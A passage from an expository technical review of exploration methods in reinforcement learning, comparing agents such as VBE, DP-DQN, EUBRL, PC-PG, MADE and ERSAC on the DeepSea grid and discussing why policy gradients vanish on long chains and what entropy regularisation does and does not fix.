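O'Donoghue and colleagues then ran neural versions of their three methods on the same grids, and the methods ranked in the same order as in the tabular experiments. They set soft Q-learning's temperature to 0.01 because this worked best on DeepSea. By the arithmetic above, that is low enough for the agent to collect a treasure it already knows about, even at N = 50, so the obstacle was finding it. They suspected that this temperature was too high for the suite's tasks with more actions, where soft Q-learning made too many random choices.

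The neural result for K-learning is weaker evidence for the bonus itself. To work well, the agent used an ensemble of ten value networks with their own random priors, as well as an ensemble that estimated uncertainty about rewards. Either ensemble could have produced some of the exploration.

### A bonus before the first visit

In the 4×4 grid, untried actions had the largest bonus because the agent could look up that their count was zero. A network that learns its bonuses from experience gets no training signal for actions the agent has never taken. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) argue in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that reward bonuses therefore work only in retrospect, because they can draw the agent back to a surprising place but give it no reason to take an action for the first time. The paper calls this missing incentive first-visit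 optimism.

Their method, VBE, gets it from random value functions. It draws a network f_i with random weights and keeps it fixed. It then makes up rewards for which f_i is exactly the right value function:

r_i = f_i(s,a) − γ f_i(s′,a′)

When these rewards are summed along a path with discounting, each term −γf_i(s′,a′) cancels against the next reward, leaving only f_i(s,a). A second network with the same architecture learns the value of these made-up rewards by Bellman updates. The value bonus for an action is the largest absolute difference, across the ensemble, between a learned network and its fixed target. The agent takes the action that maximises the estimated task value plus c times this bonus.

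For an action the agent has never taken, the two networks' outputs still differ because of their random initial weights, so the bonus is present from the start. As the agent collects data, the learned network can match its target, and the bonus can fall to zero. VBE updates one ensemble member per step, so it needs about twice as much computation as the DQN variant it is built on.

Wahab and colleagues first removed all rewards from DeepSea and counted the cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes, over 5 runs. VBE visited every reachable cell on every grid, including all 1,275 at N = 50, with only one random value function. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors covered the grids of size 30 and 35 but not the larger ones. Two methods with reward bonuses, RND and ACB, reached about 300 cells at N = 50 and then almost stopped, although RND kept slowly reaching new cells.

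A variant of VBE separates the effect of first-visit optimism from that of deep exploration. In this variant, the second network learned to copy the fixed one directly, with no made-up rewards and no Bellman updates. Untried actions still started with a large bonus, but the error at a cell reflected only the data on that cell, not what lay beyond it. The variant visited more cells than the reward-bonus methods but fewer than full VBE, so both first-visit optimism and deep exploration seem to matter.

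With the treasure restored, VBE again learned fastest and reached the best final score. RND and a single-network DQN agent with a random prior both missed the optimal policy in most runs. The DQN agent needed an ensemble to keep exploring. VBE needed an ensemble of 20 to succeed at every grid size on this version.

However, whether the reward bonuses fail depends on which future policy the agent assumes when it learns how much bonus lies ahead. If it assumes the policy that is best for task reward, that policy turns left on DeepSea until the agent has found the treasure, so the bonuses down the right-hand path probably never reach the value estimates at the top of the grid. In a test with simple linear agents, Wahab and colleagues found that RND and ACB failed under this assumption but beat VBE when the assumed policy also pursued the bonus. DEVOTE, which has a separate exploring policy,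 makes the more favourable assumption.

### Invented experience in place of an ensemble

Vashishtha's DP-DQN uses a single network instead of an ensemble. Before each episode, the agent draws 50 made-up transitions, each with a random cell, action and next cell, and a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It gives them random weights, mixes them with its real experience, and trains the network on the mixture for N/2 steps. It then freezes the network and acts greedily on it for the whole episode. Because the agent draws new transitions before each episode, its guess about where reward might be also changes.

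The weight on the made-up transitions has to fall as the agent learns, but not too soon. Early in training on DeepSea, the agent quickly collects thousands of nearly identical failures, which would outweigh the made-up transitions if each counted as evidence. DP-DQN therefore counts a real transition in proportion to how far it departs from the network's prediction, so another routine trip down the left side counts for almost nothing.

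In 10 runs at N = 20, DP-DQN first found the treasure after an average of 397 episodes and settled on the optimal path after 602. Bootstrapped DQN with 20 networks and 20 priors took 5,210 episodes and about 20 times as much computing time. Neither plain DQN nor DP-DQN without its inventions found the treasure in 10,000 episodes. In 6 runs at N = 50, DP-DQN took 1,925 episodes. Across 30 grid sizes, its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45.

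These results depend on optimism as much as on uncertainty. When Vashishtha drew the made-up rewards from a bell curve centred on zero, the agent never solved the grid at N = 20. The made-up rewards otherwise average 0.5, far more than the 0.0005 penalty for a right move, whereas rewards that average zero do not reliably outweigh that penalty over 20 steps in a row. The method also requires knowing the largest possible reward and being able to list the cells. On another test, a corridor with a decoy reward at the start, Vashishtha's made-up transitions followed the true layout and gave a reward of about 1 for moving forward and about 0 for moving back. With such beliefs, the agent hardly needed to explore, and it found the reward in its first episode.

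Results for Bootstrapped DQN, the ensemble method, vary between papers. It scaled smoothly to N = 50 in the 2019 benchmark, stopped covering the grid above N = 35 in tests by Wahab and colleagues, and took more than 20,000 episodes at N = 50 in Vashishtha's tests. The implementations differ in network size and tuning, so poor results in one paper are weak evidence about the method in general.

### When Thompson sampling struggles

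*EUBRL* returns to tables and exact planning, with a different way to combine reward and uncertainty. Most methods add a bonus to the estimated reward. EUBRL takes a weighted average:

reward used for planning = (1 − P) · r̂ + P · E

E measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about an action's reward and next state, and P is E divided by its maximum. For an action the agent has never tried, P is 1 and the reward estimate has no effect. Reward estimates based on little data are unreliable, and their errors would otherwise spread to the values of earlier cells.

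On the standard grid, over 20 runs per size, EUBRL and most of the other methods succeeded. Thompson sampling scaled poorly, although it had scaled well in the 2020 experiments. *EUBRL* attributes this to sampling too often, which causes needless exploration and makes behaviour fluctuate near the end of learning.

Different success criteria probably explain part of the difference. In the benchmark of Osband and colleagues, a run counts as solved once average regret per episode falls below 0.9. An agent that never finds the treasure has a regret of about 0.99 per episode, so collecting it in about one episode in ten is enough. *EUBRL* required the agent to match the optimal policy exactly for several episodes in a row, within 50N episodes. An agent that draws a new guess each episode could pass the easier test but fail the harder one because it still strays from the path occasionally.

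The methods differed more on a noisy version of the grid. Each move right fails with probability 1/N, so even a perfect agent reaches the treasure in only a little over a third of episodes. The rewards in both bottom corners have a standard deviation of 1, equal to the treasure's value, so a lucky draw in the left corner can look like the treasure. EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved this version in every run.

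### How much an artificial grid can show

DeepSea is deliberately unlike any real task. Osband and colleagues designed it as part of a suite of targeted tests, each of which isolates one difficulty as far as possible and can be made gradually harder. On the standard grid, the agent sees its exact position and its moves and rewards are deterministic, so it has nothing to remember and no noise to average out. When an agent with a decent learning algorithm fails, the likely cause is that it cannot keep moving in one direction without rewards along the way. DeepSea is therefore good evidence against the claim that rewarding random actions is a general exploration strategy.

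Success on the grid is less informative. An agent can pass by visiting every cell, which is feasible with 1,275 cells but impossible in an environment with too many states to visit. The usual input also gives each cell its own unit, so neighbouring cells look no more alike than distant ones, and success is only weak evidence that an agent can judge novelty in images. Small details can also bias such tests. On a related problem called River Swim, Wahab and colleagues found that standard random initialisation tended to give higher values to higher inputs, which happened to lie in the direction of the reward. This made Bootstrapped DQN look better than it was, so they reversed the input to remove the effect.

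*EUBRL* introduces a harder chain with some features DeepSea lacks. The agent starts in the middle, and each move carries a penalty of 1, while standing still carries none. The larger reward is at one end, and the smaller reward at the other end barely exceeds the total penalty for reaching it. In the noisy version, each move goes the wrong way 20% of the time. An agent that learns nothing on DeepSea still reaches the bottom of the grid and starts again, but in this chain it can stand still indefinitely.

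Entropy regularisation fails on DeepSea mainly because the agent gets no reward for partial progress. If a 20-row grid also gave a small reward halfway down the diagonal, larger than the penalties for getting there, a randomly acting agent would find it after about 1,000 episodes. If the agent then learned to reach that point reliably while keeping its later choices random, it would need about 1,000 more episodes to find the treasure. Without the halfway reward, random actions would take about a million.

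## A chain where the policy gradient vanishes: what entropy repairs and what it does not

On DeepSea the agent failed because its episodes almost never contained the treasure. Even a policy gradient computed exactly, without sampling, can be almost zero, as it is on a chain that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) built in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*.

The exact gradient is the average of the policy-gradient formula over every possible episode, weighted by its probability, rather than over the episodes the agent played. Computing it requires full knowledge of the environment, including where the reward is.

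The chain has H + 2 states in a row, and every episode starts in the first. Only one of the four actions takes the agent forward, and the only reward is 1 per step for choosing that same action in the last state. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so the agent looks ahead about H steps. With H = 20, always going forward gives a discounted return of about 7.5.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the policy gives the forward action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy's value is roughly H/8 or more below the best. The condition is mild, because at least one of four actions must have a probability of 1/4 or less, and it may be the forward action. The same bound holds for many higher derivatives, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either.

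The proposition applies to the ordinary gradient only when H is above about 560, where the bound is already near 10^−67, but much shorter chains have the same problem.

### Two factors that cannot both be large

Take a version with 20 steps. At each step, one of four actions keeps the agent on the path, and the other three drop it for good onto a dead track, which also offers four actions per step but no reward. Finishing the path pays 1. The policy has an adjustable score for each action in each state and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(score). The gradient for a score is then the chance of being in that state, times the probability of the action, times the action's advantage. For a policy that chooses uniformly:

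| Step | Chance of being on the path | Advantage of the right action | Gradient for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 × 10^−12 | 6.8 × 10^−13 |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10^−6 | 7.2 × 10^−7 | 6.8 × 10^−13 |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10^−12 | 0.75 | 6.8 × 10^−13 |

The agent is always on the path at step 1, but the right action there hardly matters because the agent will almost certainly make a mistake later. The right action matters a great deal at step 20, which the agent almost never reaches. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent needs about 75 billion updates before the policy finishes the path reliably.

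A tiny gradient usually means that a policy is close to the best one, but Agarwal and colleagues show that this inference is safe only if the learner's starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the learner starts there. On their chain, every episode begins in the first state, so the ratio is infinite. If some episodes began at step 20, the gradient there would no longer be tiny.

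The chain is hard for methods that follow the gradient, but algorithms published in 2002 need only polynomially many samples to solve it. One of them, R-MAX, treats actions it has rarely tried as if they gave the maximum reward.

### What entropy repairs

An agent with exact gradients has no data to collect, so any benefit it gets from entropy must come from something other than exploration. Ahmed and colleagues used exact gradients to test entropy on a 5 × 5 grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Always going right and always going down were both locally optimal. Exact gradient ascent ended with a suboptimal policy from about 25% of random starting points. When they added an entropy term and faded it out during training, no run ended with a suboptimal policy.

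They also computed the objective along a straight line between the parameters of the two solutions. The policies in between performed worse than either solution. With a more random policy and an entropy term, the objective changed smoothly along the line, and in some cases it increased the whole way from one solution to the other.

In simulated robots they controlled entropy directly, through the width of the bell curve from which the policy draws its movements. On Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate for a width of 1 was ten times the best rate for a width of 0.1. Policies trained with more noise earned 2 to 8 times the reward, even though they were tested without noise. On HalfCheetah the curvature of the objective barely changed with the noise, and every setting reached a similar final reward. With five runs per setting, the general trend is more reliable than the exact ratios.

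Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) explained this kind of help mathematically in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. In one example, an agent chooses once among actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Even the exact gradient first leads it to the second action, which is also better than the current average and gets over four times the push of the first because the push is proportional to an action's current probability. The agent then needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second action. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates.

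An entropy term counteracts this by raising the probability of any action that has become rare. Mei and colleagues prove that without the term the error shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so each further correct digit takes about ten times as many updates. With the term, the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Ct) for some constant C > 0, so each further digit takes a fixed number of extra updates. Optimisation theorists call this a *linear* rate.

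The difference comes from the size of the gradient near the optimum. Without entropy, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, but with entropy it is at least proportional to the square root of the error, so at an error of 0.0001 it is on the order of 0.01. Each update reduces the error by roughly the square of the gradient, so with entropy it removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

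The policy converges to the optimal policy for the entropy-regularised objective, and that policy still takes bad actions with some probability. For one-step problems, Mei and colleagues show that an agent can start with the entropy term and then switch it off, but their bound on the first stage grows like exp(1/τ). They left open how to fade the term out in problems with many steps.

*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear convergence rate to continuous states and actions. The analysis assumes that action values are a linear function of known features, up to a term that depends only on the state, and it also uses exact gradients.

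### The constant inside the fast rate

The theorem of Mei and colleagues does not say how long the agent has to wait on a long chain. That depends on the constant:

C = (1 − γ)⁴ / (S · (8/τ + 4 + 8 log A)) × μ_min × c / D

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and μ_min is the chance of starting an episode in the least likely starting state. D is the coverage ratio, now computed for the best entropy-regularised policy, and c is the smallest probability that the policy gives any action during training. The theorem requires μ_min to be positive, so that an episode can start in any state. On the chain μ_min is zero, so the theorem does not apply. In *MADE*, Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) call the existing convergence guarantees vacuous there.

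Suppose instead that each episode started in one of the chain's 22 states, chosen uniformly at random, with H = 20 and τ = 0.01. This removes most of the difficulty. But even with c at its largest possible value, 1/4, C is about 2 × 10^−13, so the bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 2.7 only after about 4 trillion updates. In practice c would be much smaller, and a step in the proof suggests that c should be squared. Worst-case bounds like this are usually loose, so the figure is a poor estimate of actual training time, but it shows that convergence at a linear rate in t can still be extremely slow.

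Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured that ordinary entropy may not give a rate polynomial in all the problem's quantities, and the later theorem is compatible with that. They proved a polynomial rate for a harsher penalty, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, whereas entropy lies between 0 and log A. Their bound on the rate also contains the coverage ratio.

In the 20-step example, the entropy gradient is exactly zero at the uniform starting policy because, as on DeepSea, every action leaves the same number of later choices. Only the reward gradient of 6.8 × 10^−13 remains. As the policy moves away from uniform, the entropy gradient starts to point back towards it. With τ = 0.01, this cancels the reward gradient at step 1 once the probability of the right action exceeds 1/4 by about 7 × 10^−11.

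Learning therefore has to begin near the end of the path, where the reward is close enough for its effect on the gradient to outweigh that of entropy. But the agent reaches step 20 in only one episode in 275 billion, and the exact gradient there shrinks in proportion, so the wait before learning begins still grows exponentially with the length of the path.

Entropy does help if the policy starts out biased towards the wrong actions. If the policy gave the right action a probability of only 1% at each step, the chance of finishing would be 10^−40 per episode. Pulling the policy back to uniform raises that chance to about 10^−12, which is the most that randomness alone can achieve on this path.

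### What a sampling agent receives

A real agent has to estimate the gradient from the episodes it has played. In the 20-step example, the estimate at step 1 equals 0.75 in one episode out of 1.1 trillion and 0 in all the others, and the exact gradient is the average of these values. About one in a million batches of a million episodes contains a success. Until the agent succeeds, the estimated reward gradient is exactly zero, and the entropy term alone keeps the policy uniform, as in the four-room corridor.

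The *natural policy gradient* rescales the gradient so that the size of an update no longer depends on how often the agent visits a state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients it comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, wherever episodes start. For the chain with H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 8,820 updates, with no entropy term. The method works because the exact advantages in the last states are large, and the improvement then spreads back to the start. With sampled gradients, an agent that has never reached those states estimates every advantage as zero, so the rescaled update is also zero.

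So a convergence proof with exact gradients shows how quickly an agent can improve its policy once it knows where the reward is. Mei and colleagues explicitly present entropy as an aid to optimisation, and cite O'Donoghue and colleagues on why it does not solve the exploration problem.

### Rewarding rare visits

Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy of the policy with a regulariser that depends on which states the policy visits. For the chain, it is the sum of √d(s,a) over all states and actions, where d(s,a) is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. A square root rises most steeply near zero, so a small increase in visits to a rarely visited state adds much more to the sum than the same increase for a frequently visited one.

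For the uniform policy in the 20-step example, without discounting, this term raises the score for the first right action with a gradient of about 0.5 times the regulariser's weight. The reward's gradient is 6.8 × 10^−13. The term favours the path because the policy seldom visits the path's later states.

One paper used exact gradients to compare four methods on the chain of Agarwal and colleagues: the plain policy gradient, two versions with entropy penalties, and the paper's own regulariser. The plain gradient was very slow. The paper's regulariser quickly converged to an optimal policy and seemed to outperform both entropy versions. Because the gradients were exact, these results are evidence only about optimisation.

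For agents that learn from samples, MADE becomes a reward bonus proportional to 1/√(N·B), where N is the total number of times the agent has tried an action in a state and B is the number of recent tries. If N is 100, the bonus is about seven times larger when only 1 of those tries was recent than when 50 were. This encourages the agent to return to states it has stopped visiting.

MADE was tested on a *bidirectional lock*, where the first action sends the agent into one of two long corridors. Each corridor has a reward at its end and a small penalty for every correct step along the way. A wrong action leads to a dead state, and the right one sometimes does too. An agent that finds the reward in one corridor can keep returning to it and never reach the other reward, which may be larger. MADE beat a plain count bonus with all three learning algorithms tested, and it roughly matched a more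 elaborate bonus that also uses the variance of the value estimates. On MiniGrid, a set of maze tasks with keys and doors, it found the best solution with 2 to 5 times fewer samples than BeBold, the strongest competing method.

### Starting from where old policies ended

The uncertainty bonus gives the agent something to pursue before it has seen any reward. It does not by itself remove the other cause of the vanishing gradient, which is that episodes always begin far from the states that matter. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, address both. The name stands for Policy Cover–Policy Gradient, and the *cover* is the set of states and actions that the agent's past policies reach. The algorithm works in rounds:

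1. It begins with a policy that chooses uniformly at random.
2. In each round, it runs the latest policy to record which states and actions that policy visits, and averages these records over all policies so far. The average is the cover.
3. It gives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest total reward possible in the problem, to every action that the cover rarely includes. All other actions get no bonus. With a table of states, this amounts to a threshold on the visit count.
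4. It trains a new policy on reward plus bonus with the natural policy gradient. To collect data, it picks a past policy at random, runs it from the usual start, stops at a random step, and lets the policy in training continue from there.
5. It updates the policy only in states where no action carries a bonus. In the others, the policy chooses uniformly among the actions that do.
6. It adds the new policy to the set and starts the next round.

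The fourth step lets the agent practise from distant states even though it can reset only to the first state. The fifth has the agent act randomly only in states it does not yet know, whereas an entropy bonus encourages random actions in every state.

In the 20-step example, suppose each round records 1,000 episodes and an action loses its bonus after ten tries. In the first round, the uniform policy reaches step 4 about 16 times and tries each action there about 4 times, so bonuses remain from step 4 onward. The dead track has lost its bonus, because most episodes ended up on it. The second policy goes straight to step 4 and explores from there, which moves the first unfamiliar step to 7. That step keeps moving forward by about three each round, and the agent finds the reward in the sixth or seventh round. Training inside each round takes further episodes, but the total stays far below the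 1.1 trillion that uniform choice needs on average.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PC-PG finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε. Ordinary policy gradient methods that start from a single state can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee extends to problems with infinitely many states if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The sample count then depends on the effective number of features.

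The guarantee also tolerates some error when the agent groups similar states together. Comparable results for count-based methods and Q-learning depend on the worst error in any state, but PC-PG's depends on the average error over the states that a good policy visits. This is an advantage if the grouping is poor only elsewhere. However, the bound multiplies the average error by 2/(1 − γ)³, which is about 18,500 at γ = 20/21. An average error of 0.001 could therefore reduce the return by up to 18.5, when the largest possible return is 21.

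The bidirectional lock that Zhang and colleagues adapted, partly from the PC-PG work, shows why PC-PG keeps its old policies. An agent with one policy and a reward bonus may explore part of one corridor, use up the bonuses there and move to the other. By the time it needs to go back, its policy may have lost the sequence of actions that led to the unexplored part, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. PC-PG still has the policy that got halfway down the first corridor and can resume training from there.

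Agarwal and colleagues found that PC-PG worked in experiments where Random Network Distillation (RND) did not reliably find the best policy. RND trains one network to copy a fixed random one and gives the agent a bonus wherever the copy is still poor. However, PC-PG has to store every past policy and keep running them, and the number of policies grows each round. MADE avoids this by estimating past visits from stored experience.

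## An actor-critic that combines entropy with an uncertainty bonus

O'Donoghue's epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic (ERSAC) keeps a single policy and changes its objective, whereas PC-PG stores its past policies. Like A3C, ERSAC is an *actor-critic*, meaning that it learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate for judging the policy's actions (the critic). ERSAC's objective contains both an entropy bonus and an uncertainty bonus, and one learned temperature sets the size of both.

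### The objective

At each step of an episode, ERSAC adds up

r̄(s,a) + σ²(s,a)/(2τ) + τH

r̄ is the reward the agent expects given its current beliefs, σ² measures its uncertainty about the action, and H is the policy's entropy in that state. J is the expected sum of these terms over an episode. K-learning uses the same three terms but plans with a learned model of the environment. ERSAC needs no model because it follows the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters.

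The temperature divides the uncertainty and multiplies the entropy, so a low τ gives large bonuses and little randomness, and a high τ gives the reverse. ERSAC chooses it by solving a two-sided problem:

max over π, min over τ, of J

The agent updates its policy to increase J and its temperature τ to decrease J. Under O'Donoghue's assumptions, the maximum of J over policies is an upper bound on the optimal policy's expected return for every τ. As in K-learning, the agent minimises over τ to make this bound as tight as possible, because a looser bound would make it more optimistic than its uncertainty justifies.

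### Where the temperature settles

The derivative of J with respect to τ is H − σ²/(2τ²), averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits. Suppose there is only one state, with two equally uncertain actions that the policy picks with equal probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ = σ/√(2H)

With σ = 1 and H = ln 2, τ is about 0.85. If σ² shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action, τ falls to about 0.085 after 100 tries. At this balance point, the uncertainty bonus and the entropy term are always equal:

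| Tries of each action | Learned τ | Bonus | τ × entropy | Bonus if τ stays at 0.85 | τ × entropy if τ stays at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.0059 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.00006 | 0.59 |

As in K-learning, the falling temperature makes the bonus fade as 1/√n, and here the entropy term fades with it. With a fixed temperature, the entropy term does not fade, so the agent keeps acting randomly long after it has learned what it needs.

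In problems with many steps, the best policy balances the total uncertainty along the agent's episodes against the total entropy. Take a DeepSea grid with 20 rows in which the agent knows where each move leads and all its reward estimates are zero. Suppose it has tried every action 100 times except the right move in the bottom-right corner, which it has never tried. That move has a bonus of 1/(2τ), and every other move has a bonus of 0.01/(2τ). For any τ, the best policy picks each path with probability proportional to exp(total bonus/τ). The path that includes the untried move is therefore exp(0.495/τ²) times as likely as any other path, but there are about a million other paths.

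| τ | Chance of following the whole path in one episode |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 in a million |
| 0.30 | 0.02% |
| 0.191 | 43% |
| 0.085 | nearly 100% |

At τ = 0.85 the policy is almost uniform, so its entropy is high and it meets little uncertainty, which pushes τ down. At τ = 0.085 the policy goes to the corner every time, so it has almost no entropy and meets a lot of uncertainty, which pushes τ up. The two effects balance at τ of about 0.191, where the agent walks the full 20 steps in 43% of episodes. With an entropy bonus alone, it would do so in about one episode in a million. With 50 rows, the same calculation gives 27%.

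### Distance and optimism

Write V for the expected return of the agent's policy and J* for the highest J that any policy can reach at the current τ. Since J* is at least the optimal return, the regret of one episode satisfies

regret ≤ J* − V = (J* − J) + (J − V)

O'Donoghue calls J* − J the *distance*. It equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the agent's policy and the best policy for the optimistic objective, summed over the steps of the episode. J − V is the *optimism*, the amount by which the bonus and the entropy term inflate the agent's value. A gradient step on the policy reduces the distance by raising J, and a gradient step on the temperature reduces the optimism by lowering J. Both steps lower the bound on regret.

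In the one-state example, the optimism σ√(2H) falls as 1/√n, from 1.18 to 0.118 over the first 100 tries. The sum of 1/√n over N tries is about 2√N, so total optimism grows only as the square root of the number of tries. O'Donoghue proves a square-root bound for the full problem too. After T steps, regret is at most of order σ√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, σ has to be of the order of the episode length L, so the bound is L√(SAT).

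The proof needs several assumptions:

- J* is an upper bound on the expected optimal return at every τ.
- Maximising over policies and minimising over τ gives the same answer in either order. This holds if any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which is not generally true of the policies that a neural network can represent.
- The agent's beliefs about different steps of the episode are independent.
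- The uncertainty about each action shrinks as σ²/n.
- The agent can represent any policy and solves the max–min problem exactly before every episode.

If the policy can only approximate the best one, with an error of up to ε per step, the regret bound increases by εT. With ε = 0.001, this term reaches 1,000 after a million steps, and it keeps growing linearly with T.

The algorithm that O'Donoghue ran takes noisy gradient steps and has no known regret guarantee. The proof mostly lacks a bound on the distance, because the bound on optimism holds for any sequence of policies, provided that τ takes its best value in each episode. A full proof would also have to show that the policy keeps up with an optimistic target that moves as data arrive. O'Donoghue suggests using convergence results for policy gradients to show this, but some, such as Mei and colleagues' linear rate, do not apply when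 every episode begins in the same state.

Theorists have since proved guarantees for other optimistic actor-critics. In *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, Tan, Fan and Wei (2025) proved the first regret bound of order √T for such an algorithm with general function approximators on problems that require deliberate exploration. Every change to the critic enlarges the set of policies the proof must cover, and with neural networks this set can grow exponentially. Their algorithm therefore rarely changes the critic, and resets the policy whenever it does.

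Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, do not use σ. Their method looks for the policy and value function with the highest estimated return that fit the transitions observed so far. Its regret is near-optimal when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The researchers still regard practical algorithms with provable efficiency as an open challenge.

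### The training loop

ERSAC changes only a few lines of an ordinary actor-critic:

1. The agent runs its current policy for 50 steps.
2. For each action it took, it computes σ from an ensemble of reward predictors.
3. It estimates the optimistic value K of each action from the observed rewards, the bonuses σ²/(2τ) and the critic's value estimates for later states. The estimate blends predictions over different numbers of steps and puts more weight on longer ones as a setting λ rises towards 1. ERSAC uses λ = 0.8.
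4. It makes an action more likely if K exceeds the critic's estimate for that state and less likely if it falls short, and adds τ times the gradient of the entropy.
5. It moves the critic's estimate towards K − τ log π(a|s), which averages to the optimistic value plus the entropy term.
6. It lowers τ if the entropy exceeds the average of σ²/(2τ²), and raises it otherwise.
7. It trains the reward predictors on the new rewards.

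This works best if the target moves smoothly. According to O'Donoghue, the best optimistic policy changes slowly as data come in, so online gradient steps can follow it. A Thompson-sampling agent's behaviour can change abruptly from one episode to the next.

In ERSAC's experiments, the reward predictors are ten extra outputs of the agent's network, each with its own fixed random prior. The variance of their predictions is the uncertainty signal.

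This signal covers less than the theory requires, because the predictors estimate only the immediate reward, while the agent is also unsure where its actions lead. In a related tabular analysis, Tarbouriech and colleagues account for unknown transitions by adding about (L − l)²/n to the reward variance at step l of an episode, a term that ERSAC's ensemble lacks. This term makes the bonus largest early in the episode, when a mistake affects the most later steps.

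Ensembles can also underestimate uncertainty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained one on clusters of data points and found that its members made similar predictions in the gaps between clusters. The usual random priors did not prevent this, because they varied almost linearly over the whole range. An agent with this fault would treat places it has never been as familiar. Priors that varied at a chosen length scale preserved the disagreement in the gaps.

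### Results on DeepSea

O'Donoghue ran four agents on grids of up to 100 rows, for at most 100,000 episodes each, with the agent's position as the input to a neural network. The simple reward bonus in this comparison added μσ to each reward, where μ was a tuned constant and σ came from the same ensemble that ERSAC used.

| Agent | Entropy term | Use of uncertainty | Deepest grid solved |
|---|---|---|---|
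| Plain actor-critic | none | none | about 14 |
| Actor-critic with simple reward bonus | none | μσ added to reward | about 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | none | ensemble of 10 value networks | about 50 |
| ERSAC | weight τ, learned | σ²/(2τ) added to reward | 100 |

The plain agent gets about as deep as random moves would. Random moves reach the treasure about once in 16,000 episodes at depth 14 and once in 131,000 at depth 17. Bootstrapped DQN solved the small grids much faster than ERSAC because it retrained heavily on stored experience, but it used far more computing power and failed suddenly beyond about 50 rows.

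The number of episodes ERSAC needed to learn grew roughly with the square of the depth. The regret bound for exact K-learning allows growth with the cube.

O'Donoghue also tried a grid with 250 rows, where random moves would need about 10^75 episodes to reach the treasure. ERSAC reached it in 99 of 100 runs within a million episodes. The agent needed a discount factor of 0.999, because at 0.99 a reward 250 steps away would count for only 8% of its size. The criterion was weaker than in the earlier tests, since a run counted if the agent reached the treasure even once, whereas the earlier grids counted as solved only if the agent reached it reliably.

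O'Donoghue knew of no other deep agent that had solved grids this deep, and later tests have mostly been shallower. Vashishtha (2026) stopped at 50 rows. In *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) went to 120 rows with HyperAgent, whose learning time grew only in proportion to depth. HyperAgent learns action values instead of a policy. Its last layer also takes a random vector as input, so one network can produce many different guesses about the values, and the agent acts on one set of guesses throughout each episode. Of these agents, ERSAC has solved the deepest grids, but the number of episodes it needs grows faster with depth than HyperAgent's.

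ERSAC was fairly robust to its other settings. It solved most or all grids up to depth 100 with λ at 0.6 or above. It solved nearly all of them when it collected 25 steps before each update, and more than 60% with only 5 steps. With a single step, it was barely better than the plain agent.

### Why a fixed temperature is fragile

One fixed value of τ worked as well on DeepSea as learning τ, but slightly different fixed values made the agent much less reliable. When ERSAC learned τ, it solved almost all the grids from a wide range of starting values.

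A 100-row grid suggests why a good fixed τ is so hard to choose. To collect a known treasure in most episodes, the agent needs τ below about 0.014, half the limit for 50 rows. At that temperature and with σ = 1, an action tried n times has a bonus of about 35/n, which takes about 3,500 tries to fall to 0.01, the total penalty for walking the whole path. So a slightly high τ makes the agent too random to return to the treasure, and a low τ keeps it exploring long after it has found the treasure. A learned τ can be larger early on and smaller later.

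### Reusing old data without losing the uncertainty

ERSAC as described learns from each step once. Most strong agents also store their experience and train on it many times, a practice called *replay*. Replay can make the uncertainty estimate too low. If the agent has tried an action once and trains on that reward a thousand times, all ten predictors will fit the reward and agree, even though the agent has only one observation.

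To fix this, O'Donoghue stores ten random numbers with each step, one per predictor, and never redraws them. Each predictor learns the reward plus its own number. After one visit, the predictions still differ because the numbers do, with a variance of 0.1 in the experiments. After n visits, each predictor has averaged its numbers and the variance falls to about 0.1/n, however often the agent has replayed the data. This matches the 1/n decay that the regret proof assumes.

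Without the noise, the agent with replay did worse than the agent without replay. With the noise, it solved DeepSea in about a quarter of the episodes that the agent without replay needed, on grids up to depth 151, and its learning time still grew quadratically. It found the treasure sooner and then took less time to start returning to it consistently. However, it was a little less reliable, reaching the treasure in 93 of 100 runs at depth 100, against 99 for the agent without replay.

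### Results on Atari and what the comparisons isolate

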